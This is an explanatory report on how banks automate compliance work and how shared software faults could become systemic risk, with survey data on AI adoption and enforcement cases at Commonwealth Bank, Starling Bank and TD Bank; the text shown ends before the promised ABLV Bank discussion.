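# Systemic risk from automating compliance work in banks and other financial institutions

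## How banks automate compliance work, and how this could become a systemic risk

Banks and other financial institutions must by law know who their customers are, look for signs of crime in the payments they handle, refuse business with people and firms under sanctions, and send accurate reports to their regulators. A compliance task is any work an institution does to meet one of these duties. A large bank handles millions of payments a day, far more than its staff could read, so software has done most of the checking for decades. For much of that time, the software applied fixed rules that people wrote. Many institutions now also use machine learning models, which learn patterns from past data, and some have begun to use AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human direction.

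Automating compliance work could spread one firm's mistake to many others. Institutions often buy compliance software from the same suppliers, and those suppliers may build on the same AI models. An error in a shared product would then affect every institution that uses it, and may persist for years if they have all cut back the staff who check the software's output. How far such an error could disrupt the financial system is an open question. There is also a good case for automating, because human checkers are slow and inconsistent, criminals use AI too, and a bank that kept to manual checks would probably catch less crime.

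### The main compliance tasks

Banks start with a know-your-customer (KYC) check on each new customer. They verify the customer's identity, find out who owns the customer and what it does if it is a company, and decide how risky the relationship is. They repeat the check from time to time, more often for riskier customers. Sanctions screening compares customers, and the parties to each payment, with official lists of people and firms that the institution may not deal with. Names can be spelled in many ways, especially across alphabets, so the software has to look for near matches, and most of the matches it finds are innocent people with similar names. Transaction monitoring searches customers' payments for signs of money laundering or other crime. Banks with trading desks also watch trades for insider dealing and market manipulation. Regulated institutions also compile figures for their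 supervisors, for instance on their capital.

In the checking tasks, the software can flag a harmless case (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). False positives are expensive but visible, because staff have to review them and customers whose payments are stuck complain. A false negative draws no attention, because the payment goes through, the customer is satisfied, and staff have one fewer case to review.

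### One payment, from rule to report

Suppose a small furniture importer in Leeds told its bank when it opened its account that it expected turnover of about £40,000 a month and would buy from suppliers in Poland. Over three days, eleven strangers pay a total of £58,000 into the account. The next morning, the importer sends £55,000 to a trading company in a country where it has never bought anything.

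Sanctions screening happens before the money leaves the bank. Software compares the recipient's name with the sanctions lists and, if it finds no close match, releases the payment within seconds. Transaction monitoring usually happens later, often in an overnight run. The payment record must first move from the payments system to the monitoring system, where it is combined with the customer's history and KYC profile. This transfer is easy to forget, but the monitoring system cannot examine a payment it never receives.

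If the bank uses rules, one of them might create an alert, a case for further review, whenever a business sends out more than 80% of what it received over the previous three days and the sum exceeds £25,000. The importer sent out 95%, so the software creates an alert. If the bank uses a machine learning model, the model combines many features of the account, such as its age and the number of new senders, into a score, and the software creates an alert when the score passes a threshold. A model can detect combinations of features that nobody thought to write into a rule, but it is harder to explain why it scored one payment high and another low than to read a rule and dispute it. People choose the thresholds for both rules and models, partly based on how many alerts their colleagues can review.

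A first reviewer opens the alert, often with only minutes to spend on it. The reviewer compares the payment with the KYC profile and either closes the case with a short note or passes it on. At most banks, most alerts are closed at this stage as false positives. The reviewer contributes ordinary knowledge of the world, such as the fact that a florist's takings jump in February. The customer here is a furniture importer, and the payment has no such explanation, so the case goes to an investigator, who may spend days looking up the eleven senders, searching for linked accounts, perhaps asking the importer for an invoice, and writing up the findings. In the UK, a nominated officer then decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. A US bank sends its report to the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, generally within 30 days of detecting the suspicious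 facts. The bank may not tip off the customer. It does not have to prove a crime, only report its suspicion to the authorities, who handle any further investigation.

The staff who handle alerts work only on cases the software has selected, so they can dismiss false positives but don't see the payments it missed. If the transfer of records silently drops one type of payment, or someone sets the threshold ten times too high, nobody reviews the importer's £55,000 payment, however careful the reviewers are. To find such errors, staff have to check payments that raised no alert. They can sample cases just below the threshold, send test payments through the system, or compare the number of records at both ends of the transfer. Far fewer people do this work than review alerts, and a bank under pressure to clear its backlog gets no immediate benefit from it.

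Institutions now use software at nearly every stage of the process. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft on the use of AI. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that institutions use AI to verify documents and identities in KYC checks, and neural networks and similar models to spot unusual transactions and hidden links between them. Some medium-sized and large institutions also use generative AI in money-laundering investigations to gather information from several sources and draft the investigator's narrative. Institutions reported faster and more accurate KYC checks, and authorities had noted fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. The drop in false negatives is more important but harder to measure, because nobody has a full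 list of the crimes that a bank missed.

In one case in the draft, a large international bank went further. It already had systems that monitored more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. It then built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, and its fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. Comparing two half-years can't separate the agent's effect from that of other changes, but the fall is large enough to take seriously. When a bank misses a fraud, it soon finds out because the customer complains, but there is no such customer to report missed money laundering. If banks take the same approach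 to money laundering, AI will help to decide what counts as suspicious, and the analysts who approve its rules will get much less feedback about the ones that fail.

### How widely institutions use AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's news account of the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warned that each survey reached a different set of firms.

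The questions about agents went only to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. DIGIT reported that 80% of them had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The same share used agents to support people's decisions, while 46% had agents that act within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. For sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, no more than 9% of firms used agents or expected to within the year.

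None of these percentages covers compliance work alone, so they can only suggest how widely AI is used in the alert process. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were back-office functions, the category that includes compliance. The most common of the four was process automation, which 79% of respondents were at least piloting. The report also found that 53% of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. That is too little to pay for a team to build models, so most of these firms presumably buy them.

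The UK figures on suppliers support this. The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI use cases. By 2026, DIGIT reported, their share of AI systems was 39%, and their share of the systems that firms rated highly material had risen from 35% to 53%. The three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

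The change is recent. In October 2025, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* described institutions as cautious about generative AI, with apparently limited use in critical functions. A year later, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported. Its use is clearly growing, though many of these systems are probably writing and coding assistants rather than anything a regulator would call critical.

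### What human oversight can mean

Banks and regulators often answer worries about automation by saying that a person remains involved, which can mean very different things. In the FSB draft, human-in-the-loop means that a person approves every decision the AI makes. Human-on-the-loop means that a person steps in periodically or only when necessary, for example when the system signals low confidence in its output. Under human-in-command, the loosest of the three, people decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its limits. The FSB considers this suitable for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The draft also lists kill switches, which let a person halt or restrict the system, a right for customers to appeal against its decisions, and "AI-in-the-loop", in which another AI system helps people monitor the first.

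A single bank can have several of these arrangements at once without realizing it. A person approves each suspicious activity report, so the alert process is human-in-the-loop. For the millions of payments that raise no alert, the process is human-on-the-loop at best. A bank can therefore truthfully say that a person approves every report it sends, even if nobody checks the other payments for false negatives, the suspicious ones that the system missed.

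Meaningful human review requires a person with the time, knowledge and authority to examine the output and change it. The FSB similarly distinguishes meaningful oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, from nominal oversight that exists only to satisfy a formal requirement. Automation bias and rubber-stamping commonly weaken review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experiments have found it in experts as well as novices. Rubber-stamping is the routine approval of outputs without real review, and it can result from workload or targets as easily as from misplaced trust. The FSB suggests that firms check reviewers' records and investigate when someone repeatedly approves an agent's recommendations without changes. Such a record does not prove that the reviewer was careless, because a careful reviewer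 would also approve the recommendations if the agent were right.

Regulators do not fully agree on how far firms can rely on a human in the loop. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to keep overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. By October the FSB had put more emphasis on human intervention. In its final guidance, it asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the ground that agents do not reason as people do.

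These positions are compatible up to a point. Accountability gives a senior manager a reason to pay for good checking, and a firm cannot have a person approve millions of decisions a day. But a manager can be held accountable for a fault only after someone discovers it, and has little to act on until then. Approval triggers can also miss faults, because an agent that wrongly treats a case as routine may never trigger a review.

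### From one bank's fault to systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working properly. In 2009, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined it more exactly for the G20 as a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. By this definition, a bank that launders money for years and pays a huge fine has done real harm, but the harm is not systemic if the bank's customers can still pay their rent and other banks still lend.

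For a fault in compliance software to clear that bar, four things have to happen:

1. A fault is silent and affects many cases. The software appears to work normally while it misses or mishandles them.
2. Thin review fails to catch it. Too few people look at the output, or they look only at the part that the fault does not touch.
3. Other institutions share it, because they use the same software, data, model or supplier.
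4. The joint failure harms the financial system, beyond the penalties and repair costs of the firms involved.

If any one of these does not happen, the fault does not become a systemic risk in this way. A fault that people notice gets fixed within days, and an unnoticed fault at one bank remains that bank's problem unless the bank is very large or closely tied to others.

Third-party concentration is easily confused with algorithmic monoculture. Concentration means that many institutions depend on a few outside suppliers. Monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same or very similar algorithms, which can happen without obvious concentration. For example, twenty banks might buy from twenty software firms that all send their hardest cases to the same language model. An authority that counted suppliers would conclude that this market was diverse. Even using different models may not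 help much, since in tests they have often made the same mistakes.

Supervisors already monitor parts of this path. Since 2024 the FSB has singled out four weaknesses in finance that AI could worsen: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber attacks, and poor models, data or governance. The first and last cover much of what could go wrong with compliance software. Of the four, authorities measure correlation least. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation, and only a few respondents collected data on correlations linked to AI. Those data concerned trading, where similar models might lead firms to buy and sell together. They did not cover the risk that firms' compliance systems all miss the same crimes.

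The last step is the least obvious, because missed crimes do not by themselves stop a payment system. Compliance faults could still cause wider disruption in a few ways. A fault that produces false positives could freeze legitimate payments at many banks on the same day. It would be noticed quickly, but could do damage before anyone repaired it. A fault that produces false negatives would do its damage when it was discovered. Every affected bank would have to start a look-back review, re-examining past cases to find what the faulty control had missed, and all of them would be trying to hire the same investigators. Foreign banks that process payments on their behalf might stop doing so, and depositors might withdraw their money. A fault in regulatory reporting could leave supervisors with wrong figures for many banks just when they needed accurate data.

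### Twenty banks and one hidden fault

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how sharing and review interact. Twenty banks run transaction monitoring, and each has a 2% chance per year of acquiring a serious hidden fault. In the first case, every bank has its own system, and faults occur independently. In the second, all twenty share one system, so either all of them have the fault or none do.

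The expected number of faulty banks is 0.4 a year (20 × 0.02) in both versions, so a regulator who tracked only the average would see no difference between them. With separate systems, there is a 33% chance each year that at least one bank is faulty, a 0.7% chance that three or more are, and about a 1 in 10^34 chance (0.02^20) that all twenty are. With one shared system, no bank is faulty in 98% of years, and all twenty are faulty at once in the other 2%.

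Suppose twenty banks share a fault, and each bank's review team has the same chance of finding it. The teams search independently, and any bank that finds the fault warns the others, who then fix it. The fault then survives only if all twenty teams miss it.

| Chance that one bank finds the fault | Chance that it stays hidden at all twenty | Yearly chance of a hidden fault at all twenty |
|---|---|---|
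| 30% | 0.7^20, about 0.08% | about 1 in 63,000 |
| 5% | 0.95^20, about 36% | about 1 in 140 |
| 1% | 0.99^20, about 82% | about 1 in 61 |

Between the top row and the middle one, each bank's review becomes six times weaker, and the chance that no bank finds the fault becomes about 450 times higher. No single bank would foresee this increase, because each would see only that it had trimmed a review team that rarely found anything.

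The same arithmetic also gives a good reason to share a system: twenty teams examine one product, and every bank benefits when any of them finds a fault. When banks have separate systems, a warning from one does not help the others, because they do not have that fault. If each team has a 30% chance of detecting a fault, the expected number of banks left with a hidden fault is 0.28 with separate systems and about 0.0003 with a shared one. Even if the chance is only 5%, the expected number is 0.38 with separate systems and 0.14 with a shared one.

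That benefit depends heavily on the assumptions, and two of them look doubtful. Reviewers at different banks are unlikely to be independent if they all look only at alerts, or all use the same AI assistant to read them. If one in ten shared faults is invisible to every team, and the teams find the rest at the 30% rate, the chance that a fault stays hidden at every bank rises from 0.08% to about 10%. A bank that finds a fault may also not warn the others, because it fears a penalty or has signed a contract that keeps the supplier's defects confidential. If no bank warns the others, then at the 30% rate an average of 14 of the 20 banks keep the fault, and there is a 98% chance that at least ten do.

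The example also gives the shared system the same 2% fault rate as the separate ones, which may be too high. A supplier with twenty customers can afford more testing than any one of them could, and it sees more cases. If we again leave review aside, how low the shared system's fault rate has to be depends on how harm grows with the number of faulty banks. If twenty faulty banks do twenty times the harm of one, the shared system does less harm on average at any rate below 2%. If harm grows with the square of the number, because banks in trouble together make things worse for one another, the shared system's rate has to fall to about 0.14% a year, roughly a fourteenth of the separate systems' rate, to do no more harm on average than they do.

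## Faults that went unnoticed for years at Commonwealth Bank and Starling Bank

Two enforcement cases suggest that a serious fault can realistically stay hidden for a long time, as the twenty-bank example assumed. Three automated controls at Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, and Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, failed for between 20 months and five and a half years before the banks traced the faults. All three controls kept running and did part of their job, and nobody at either bank was comparing what they did with what they should have done.

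### The missing transaction code at Commonwealth Bank

In May 2012, Commonwealth Bank began to install machines that accepted cash deposits. The machines counted the notes and credited the account at once, and the money could then be transferred, even abroad. Anyone with a bank card could pay cash into a Commonwealth Bank account at any hour, with no daily limit. The bank started with five machines, which took in A$868,825 in their first month. Five years later it had 805, which took in about A$1.7 billion a month.

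Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. These threshold reports require no suspicion and no judgement, so they suit software well. The bank and AUSTRAC later set out what went wrong in a statement of agreed facts, which the bank published with its press release, Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). It happened in four steps:

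1. The bank gave machine deposits two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013. A program searched the bank's records for these codes and created a report wherever the cash came to A$10,000 or more. The bank tested the program at launch, and it worked.
2. In June 2012, the bank learned that customers who had deposited only cash were seeing an error message in online banking.
3. Around November 2012, the bank dealt with the message by giving some cash deposits a third code, 5000.
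4. Nobody added 5000 to the codes that the reporting program searched for. From 5 November 2012, the program skipped every deposit that carried it.

By 1 September 2015, the program had missed 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million, about 95% of all the large cash deposits at the machines. Of these, 1,656 were linked to money-laundering syndicates that police were investigating. Another six came from customers whom the bank had assessed as a potential terrorism risk.

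The fault came to light after 7 August 2015, when the bank sent AUSTRAC a suspicious activity report (in Australia, a "suspicious matter report") that mentioned two large deposits at the machines. AUSTRAC could not find the two matching threshold reports and asked the bank about them four days later. The bank then traced the cause of the fault, which had lasted nearly three years, and filed all the missing reports by 24 September.

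Another fault affected the same bank over almost the same period. Its transaction monitoring applied different rules to personal and commercial accounts, so it relied on a field that recorded each account's type. In October 2012, an error in merging data from two systems left that field blank for 778,370 accounts, and the rules stopped working properly for them. The bank found the error itself in June 2014 and corrected the code by September, but it did not finish filling in the blank fields until October 2015. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored. A large machine deposit into one of these accounts might have triggered neither a threshold report nor an alert.

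In June 2018, the Federal Court approved a A$700 million penalty that AUSTRAC and the bank had agreed (Yates, 2018). The late threshold reports accounted for A$125 million of it and the monitoring fault for A$100 million. The remaining two thirds or so was mostly for failures by management and staff, such as never properly assessing the risks of the machines. The judge accepted that the bank had not broken the law deliberately. The penalty was about 7% of the bank's profit in its 2017 financial year, a significant loss but not a threat to its survival.

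### What the bank's directors and managers missed

Australia's prudential regulator, which supervises the soundness of banks, set up an inquiry into how Commonwealth Bank was run. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) found that the bank's internal auditors had issued three "Red" reports, their most serious kind, on its money-laundering controls between 2013 and 2016. The auditors had repeatedly warned about the conditions that let the missing code persist, though they had not spotted the fault itself. In 2015, they noted that an issue from 2013 had not progressed because nobody was responsible for the bank's processes in this area. In 2016, they listed the completeness of data flows among the work still to be done.

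The board's audit committee did little with these warnings. Its members relied on summaries and did not routinely receive or ask for the full Red reports. They also did not systematically track whether managers fixed the problems. In December 2014, the auditors found that managers had closed four out of five money-laundering control issues without fully addressing the risks.

Laker and colleagues also heard that people at the bank assumed its controls were satisfactory because losses had been low. Low losses are weak evidence that any control works, and almost no evidence that a compliance control works, because a missing report costs the bank nothing until a regulator notices. No one checked the whole process, from the deposit at the machine to the report reaching AUSTRAC. When a committee met in November 2016 to consider whose pay to cut over the missed reports, it could not work out who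 had been responsible. The executives who had run the rollout had left, and few documents remained.

The inquiry also found a gap in how the bank handled changes. The risk function had to approve new products, but not later changes that materially altered the bank's risks, except for mergers and acquisitions. A stricter rule might not have helped in this case, because a new code to get rid of an error message would hardly have looked like a change in risk to anyone who didn't know that the reporting program depended on it.

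### 39 names out of 3,088 at Starling Bank

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. The UK government's Consolidated List names everyone under UK financial sanctions. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on the bank, a configuration error meant that from 20 July 2017 Starling's software compared individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. These were 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, so the screening ignored almost 99% of them.

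In January 2023, Starling's compliance staff began a full review of sanctions screening. On 30 January, they found that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022 because of how it was configured. Starling corrected the configuration by 10 February and screened its 3.5 million active customers again over the next two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. The bank found that at least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

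The review also explained why the error had lasted. Starling had no set method for testing its screening system, either when it installed the system or later, and no record that anyone had tested it. Managers received no figures on the number of sanctions alerts. The bank was also screening payments with a tool designed to screen customers. When it rechecked almost four million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts and found potential sanctions breaches.

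Starling's fault was less hidden than Commonwealth Bank's missing code. In March 2021, the FCA told Starling in a letter that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling had accepted the risk of missing someone who had moved to the UK without the authorities' knowledge, and the FCA thought it had given little reason for doing so. In February 2022, the FCA reminded Starling and thousands of other firms to screen against the latest full list. The gap lasted 22 months after the 2021 letter, so this part of the case is better evidence of poor follow-up than of a fault that was hard to find.

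The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, but only partly for the screening. Starling had also agreed in 2021 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, and then opened 54,359 such accounts, partly because nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems about the agreement. Commonwealth Bank seems to have had a similar problem. It did not arrange for the deposit-machine business and the team that ran the reporting systems to tell each other about changes that might affect the reports until after it discovered that reports were missing. At both banks, people could change software without knowing which legal duties depended on it.

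Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full. The FCA said when it announced the fine that the bank had left the financial system "wide open to criminals". That is a fair description of the exposure, but the known harm was much smaller. In setting the penalty, the FCA judged that there was little or no risk of loss to consumers or other market users. The fault did not spread to other banks and, like the two at Commonwealth Bank, arose in one bank's own set-up.

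### What a reviewer could have seen

From 2012 to 2017, reviewers at Commonwealth Bank worked through about 234,000 alerts and filed more than 44,000 suspicious activity reports. They worked from a queue of alerts, and nothing in it showed that the alerts the 778,370 accounts should have produced were missing, so monitoring would have appeared to work to anyone judging by those totals. A reviewer who opened one of the accounts might have noticed the blank field, but without an alert there was usually no reason to open it. The threshold reports did not depend on this queue, because the program created them automatically.

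When software raises no alert, reviewers have nothing to review, so giving Commonwealth Bank's team more people, better training and more time for each case would mainly have shortened the queue. In July 2016, the bank rated the remaining risk from its deposit machines as low, partly because staff were filing suspicious activity reports about machine deposits, which it took to mean that monitoring was working. The reports showed that monitoring caught some suspicious deposits, but not what share it missed.

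The best clue to the unnoticed fault came from comparing suspicious activity reports with threshold reports. The suspicious activity report of August 2015 mentioned deposits that should have had their own threshold reports. The bank had been reporting suspicions about the machines since March 2014, so both it and AUSTRAC may have held similar clues for more than a year. An investigator writing up a suspicious customer had no particular reason to check whether the separate, fully automatic process for threshold reports had also worked.

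Starling went seven months without any sanctions alerts for individuals, which was the clue to the fault. In the middle of that period, in November 2022, the bank had a backlog of customer screening alerts, presumably about other things, such as customers' political connections or bad press. Staff with too many alerts are unlikely to wonder why one kind has stopped arriving.

False positives create work, but here they would have been a useful sign that screening was working. After the repair, Starling got roughly one alert for every 73 customers, most of them probably false positives. A system that compares millions of names with thousands of others and never flags an innocent person is almost certainly broken, but a manager told to reduce false positives could easily mistake their absence for success.

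A count of alerts, which Starling has since introduced, would have exposed its fault within weeks of the alerts stopping. A similar count of reports would not have helped much at Commonwealth Bank. The bank filed about 2.3 million threshold reports across all its branches and machines over the period, or around 66,000 a month, while the missing ones averaged about 1,600 a month. When the bank later began to track the monthly total, it ranged from 60,000 to 80,000, so a loss of that size would not have stood out. The gap was obvious only in the figures for the deposit machines, where 95% of the reports were missing.

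A more reliable check starts with what the software should have flagged. In September 2017, Commonwealth Bank began to list every machine deposit of A$10,000 or more and match it to a threshold report. It now also searches every week for accounts with a blank type field. Neither check requires anyone to judge whether a customer is suspicious, and each could have found the fault it looks for early. The bank introduced the matching two years after it repaired the code and a month after AUSTRAC took it to court.

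### The objection that these were ordinary errors

In its December 2017 response to the lawsuit, Commonwealth Bank admitted that it had filed the 53,506 reports late but argued that a single systems error had caused all the delays, according to Investor Daily, an Australian financial news site. This was true, and it supports a reasonable objection to giving either case much weight. Programmers often forget to update lists, machine learning was not to blame, and people doing the work by hand would also have missed cases.

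On 40 occasions, Commonwealth Bank's staff failed to report suspicious behaviour on time because the team wrongly believed it did not have to report a customer again within three months for the same pattern. In 22 of those cases, they never reported it. Staff also misunderstood what to do with information from the police, and left some alerts unread for months. In 20 cases, money laundering continued during the 30 days' notice that the bank gave customers before closing their accounts. The three-month rule shows that one mistaken office policy can make a whole team repeat the same error, much as a faulty line of code can.

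The penalties suggest that some of these human mistakes were individually worse than the failures in threshold reporting. Yates accepted penalties totalling A$125 million for 149 late or missing suspicious activity reports, the same as for all 53,506 threshold reports. That is about A$839,000 for each suspicious activity report and A$2,300 for each threshold report. The 149 cases involved people whom the bank already had grounds to suspect. They came from a lawsuit about particular customers, so they are weak evidence of how often staff erred overall.

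Automation also made the repairs much faster. Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks, which clerks could not have done. The deposits missed at Commonwealth Bank amounted to only 2.3% of its threshold reports, and clerks filling in 66,000 forms a month might well have missed more.

The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that manual work would have been more accurate on average, but a weaker answer to the worry about hidden faults, because the software's misses were concentrated in one place. Suppose clerks miss 2.3% of large deposits at random. Someone who makes five such deposits then has about a 1 in 155 million chance of avoiding a report every time. If each deposit has a 95% chance of going unreported, as at the machines, the chance is 77%. The 77% figure treats the deposits as independent, which probably understates the problem. The code depended on the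 type of deposit, so a person who always paid in cash the same way could have escaped every time. Launderers did not need to know about the fault to benefit from it, and the machines already attracted them by allowing anonymous deposits.

Some clerks would probably also have asked what an unfamiliar code next to an A$12,000 cash deposit meant, whereas the program skipped the deposit.

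## What large compliance failures did to TD Bank and ABLV Bank

Commonwealth Bank and Starling paid their fines and carried on, so TD Bank and ABLV Bank are better tests of whether a compliance failure can threaten a bank or the financial system. In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty to crimes that resulted from years of neglected monitoring. It paid about $3 billion in penalties and stayed profitable. In February 2018, US authorities accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of laundering money as a business. Ten days later, before anyone had imposed a penalty, European authorities declared that it was failing. Where each bank got its dollars and deposits explains much more of this difference than how bad its compliance was.

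### What TD Bank's monitoring left out

TD Bank is the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank. When it installed its transaction monitoring software in 2008, it adopted some of the vendor's ready-made rules without asking whether they suited its business, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). From about 2011, the software examined no domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers that carry wages and bill payments between US banks. It also skipped most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, and many other types of transaction. According to the criminal charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, a total of 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

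By these figures, the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. TD had never really adopted a policy of concentrating on larger payments, though a bank could defend one. It had not systematically reviewed the exclusions since 2008. When a regulator found the gap, the bank replied that it had always rated ACH payments as low risk, but then could not find any document to support this.

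Much of the $18.3 trillion must have been legitimate payments such as wages, rent and household bills. Prosecutors identified about $671 million that three laundering networks had moved through the bank, though the true total is probably higher. The largest network, run by Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million. Sze carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and sent it on by wire or official bank cheque. In about 2011, TD had switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust and restore them, but it left them off until late 2022.

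Both staff and software failed. Sze gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Other branch staff reported members of the network internally, but a manager in the investigations unit told them they did not need to report the same people again for six months. Some concluded that head office considered the activity acceptable.

A few of TD's faults went unnoticed, as Commonwealth Bank's missing code did. In July 2023, the bank discovered that some international wires carried "US" in the field for the destination country, so the rules for high-risk countries did not apply to them. The error affected 7.31% of outgoing international wires in June 2023, and staff thought it might be ten years old. But employees had known about the much larger ACH gap since at least 2012, when some of them proposed a rule to close it and a senior manager refused. Others raised it again in 2019 and 2020.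 The ACH gap therefore persisted because the staff who found it lacked the authority to spend money on fixing it, not because too few people were looking.

### How a flat budget limited monitoring

A bank whose review budget cannot grow can add a monitoring rule only by letting a backlog of alerts build up or by removing alerts elsewhere. TD's executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", expecting every department's budget to stay the same from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in its 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

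In 2018, TD had more than 70,000 overdue alerts, and staff handled fewer than 60% of alerts within the bank's target time. When a senior executive questioned in 2019 whether the work had enough resources, the group's head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD cleared this backlog in 2020 after hiring more staff and paying for overtime.

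The budget also affected TD's monitoring rules. The Department of Justice found that TD added no rules from 2014 to 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN says TD added a dozen between 2013 and 2015, so the agencies disagree slightly about when the freeze began. When TD considered updating its list of high-risk countries for cash machine withdrawals, it calculated that adding every high-risk country would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. Managers approved only those changes to the country rules that would not increase false positives.

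TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, is the clearest example of a control that had little practical effect. The bank offered Zelle from 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules designed for wire transfers. One raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days, and the other when an account sent at least $9,000. Zelle limited a customer to $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules would hardly ever produce an alert, and the bank expected fewer than ten a month. In July 2021, its managers told a regulator that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was literally true. Staff asked for a rule that suited small, frequent payments. Management replied in late 2021 that new rules were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

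TD also stopped sampling payments just below its rules' thresholds, the check most likely to find what the rules missed. In 2018, after another US bank had settled charges partly over its decision to stop this testing, the official who later became TD's head of US anti-money-laundering compliance assured a committee that TD did it for every rule. TD had effectively stopped by then, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules.

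In 2023, TD compared its old software with its planned replacement. The new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%, and TD estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. These figures roughly indicate how much review TD had avoided by keeping its budget flat. They also support the case for automation, because a bank that could review alerts cheaply and well would have less reason to suppress them. But TD's managers also postponed data feeds, new rules and testing to save money, so cheaper review alone would not have been enough.

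TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements. It neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings, which include many of the details about backlogs and staffing.

### A $3 billion penalty and a cap on growth

The Justice Department imposed a $1.43 billion criminal penalty on TD Bank and $452.4 million in forfeiture, and FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion civil penalty, the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. The agencies credited some of these payments against one another, so the total was $3.09 billion. That was more than the US bank's entire 2023 profit of about $2.3 billion, though its Canadian parent group earned far more. TD also accepted five years of probation and independent monitors.

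The cap on assets could cost TD more than the fines. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), the combined assets of TD's two US banks, averaged over two quarters, may not exceed their level on 30 September 2024, which Banking Dive put at $434 billion. If the banks miss the deadline for fixing their problems, the OCC can make them shrink their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. Three cuts of 7% would remove about a fifth of their assets. The banks also need the OCC's consent to open a branch, and before they pay a dividend, their directors must certify that they have put enough money and staff into fixing the problems.

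TD's shares fell by about 6% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently expected lower profits, but depositors did not run. Over the next year, the bank chose to shrink to leave room under the cap for the business it wanted to keep. By late 2025, its US operation had $382 billion of assets, 12% below the limit, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. The group sold its stake in the broker Charles Schwab in February 2025 and, according to TD's *Disciplined Execution*, planned to return about C$15 billion of the proceeds to its shareholders, which a group struggling to fund itself would not have done.

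TD was still making the repairs in December 2026. Its chief executive, Raymond Chun, expected to complete management's planned actions during 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). The bank had spent US$561 million on them that year and expected to spend another US$350 million to US$400 million the next. The cap was presumably still in force, since it lasts until the OCC ends its order, which requires TD to have fixed everything the order covers. Even so, BNN Bloomberg's *TD raises dividend, reports $4.20B Q4 profit* (2026) reported that the group's profit for the latest quarter was C$4.20 billion, up from C$3.28 billion a year earlier. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) described rapidly growing US profits and a plan for 100 new US branches.

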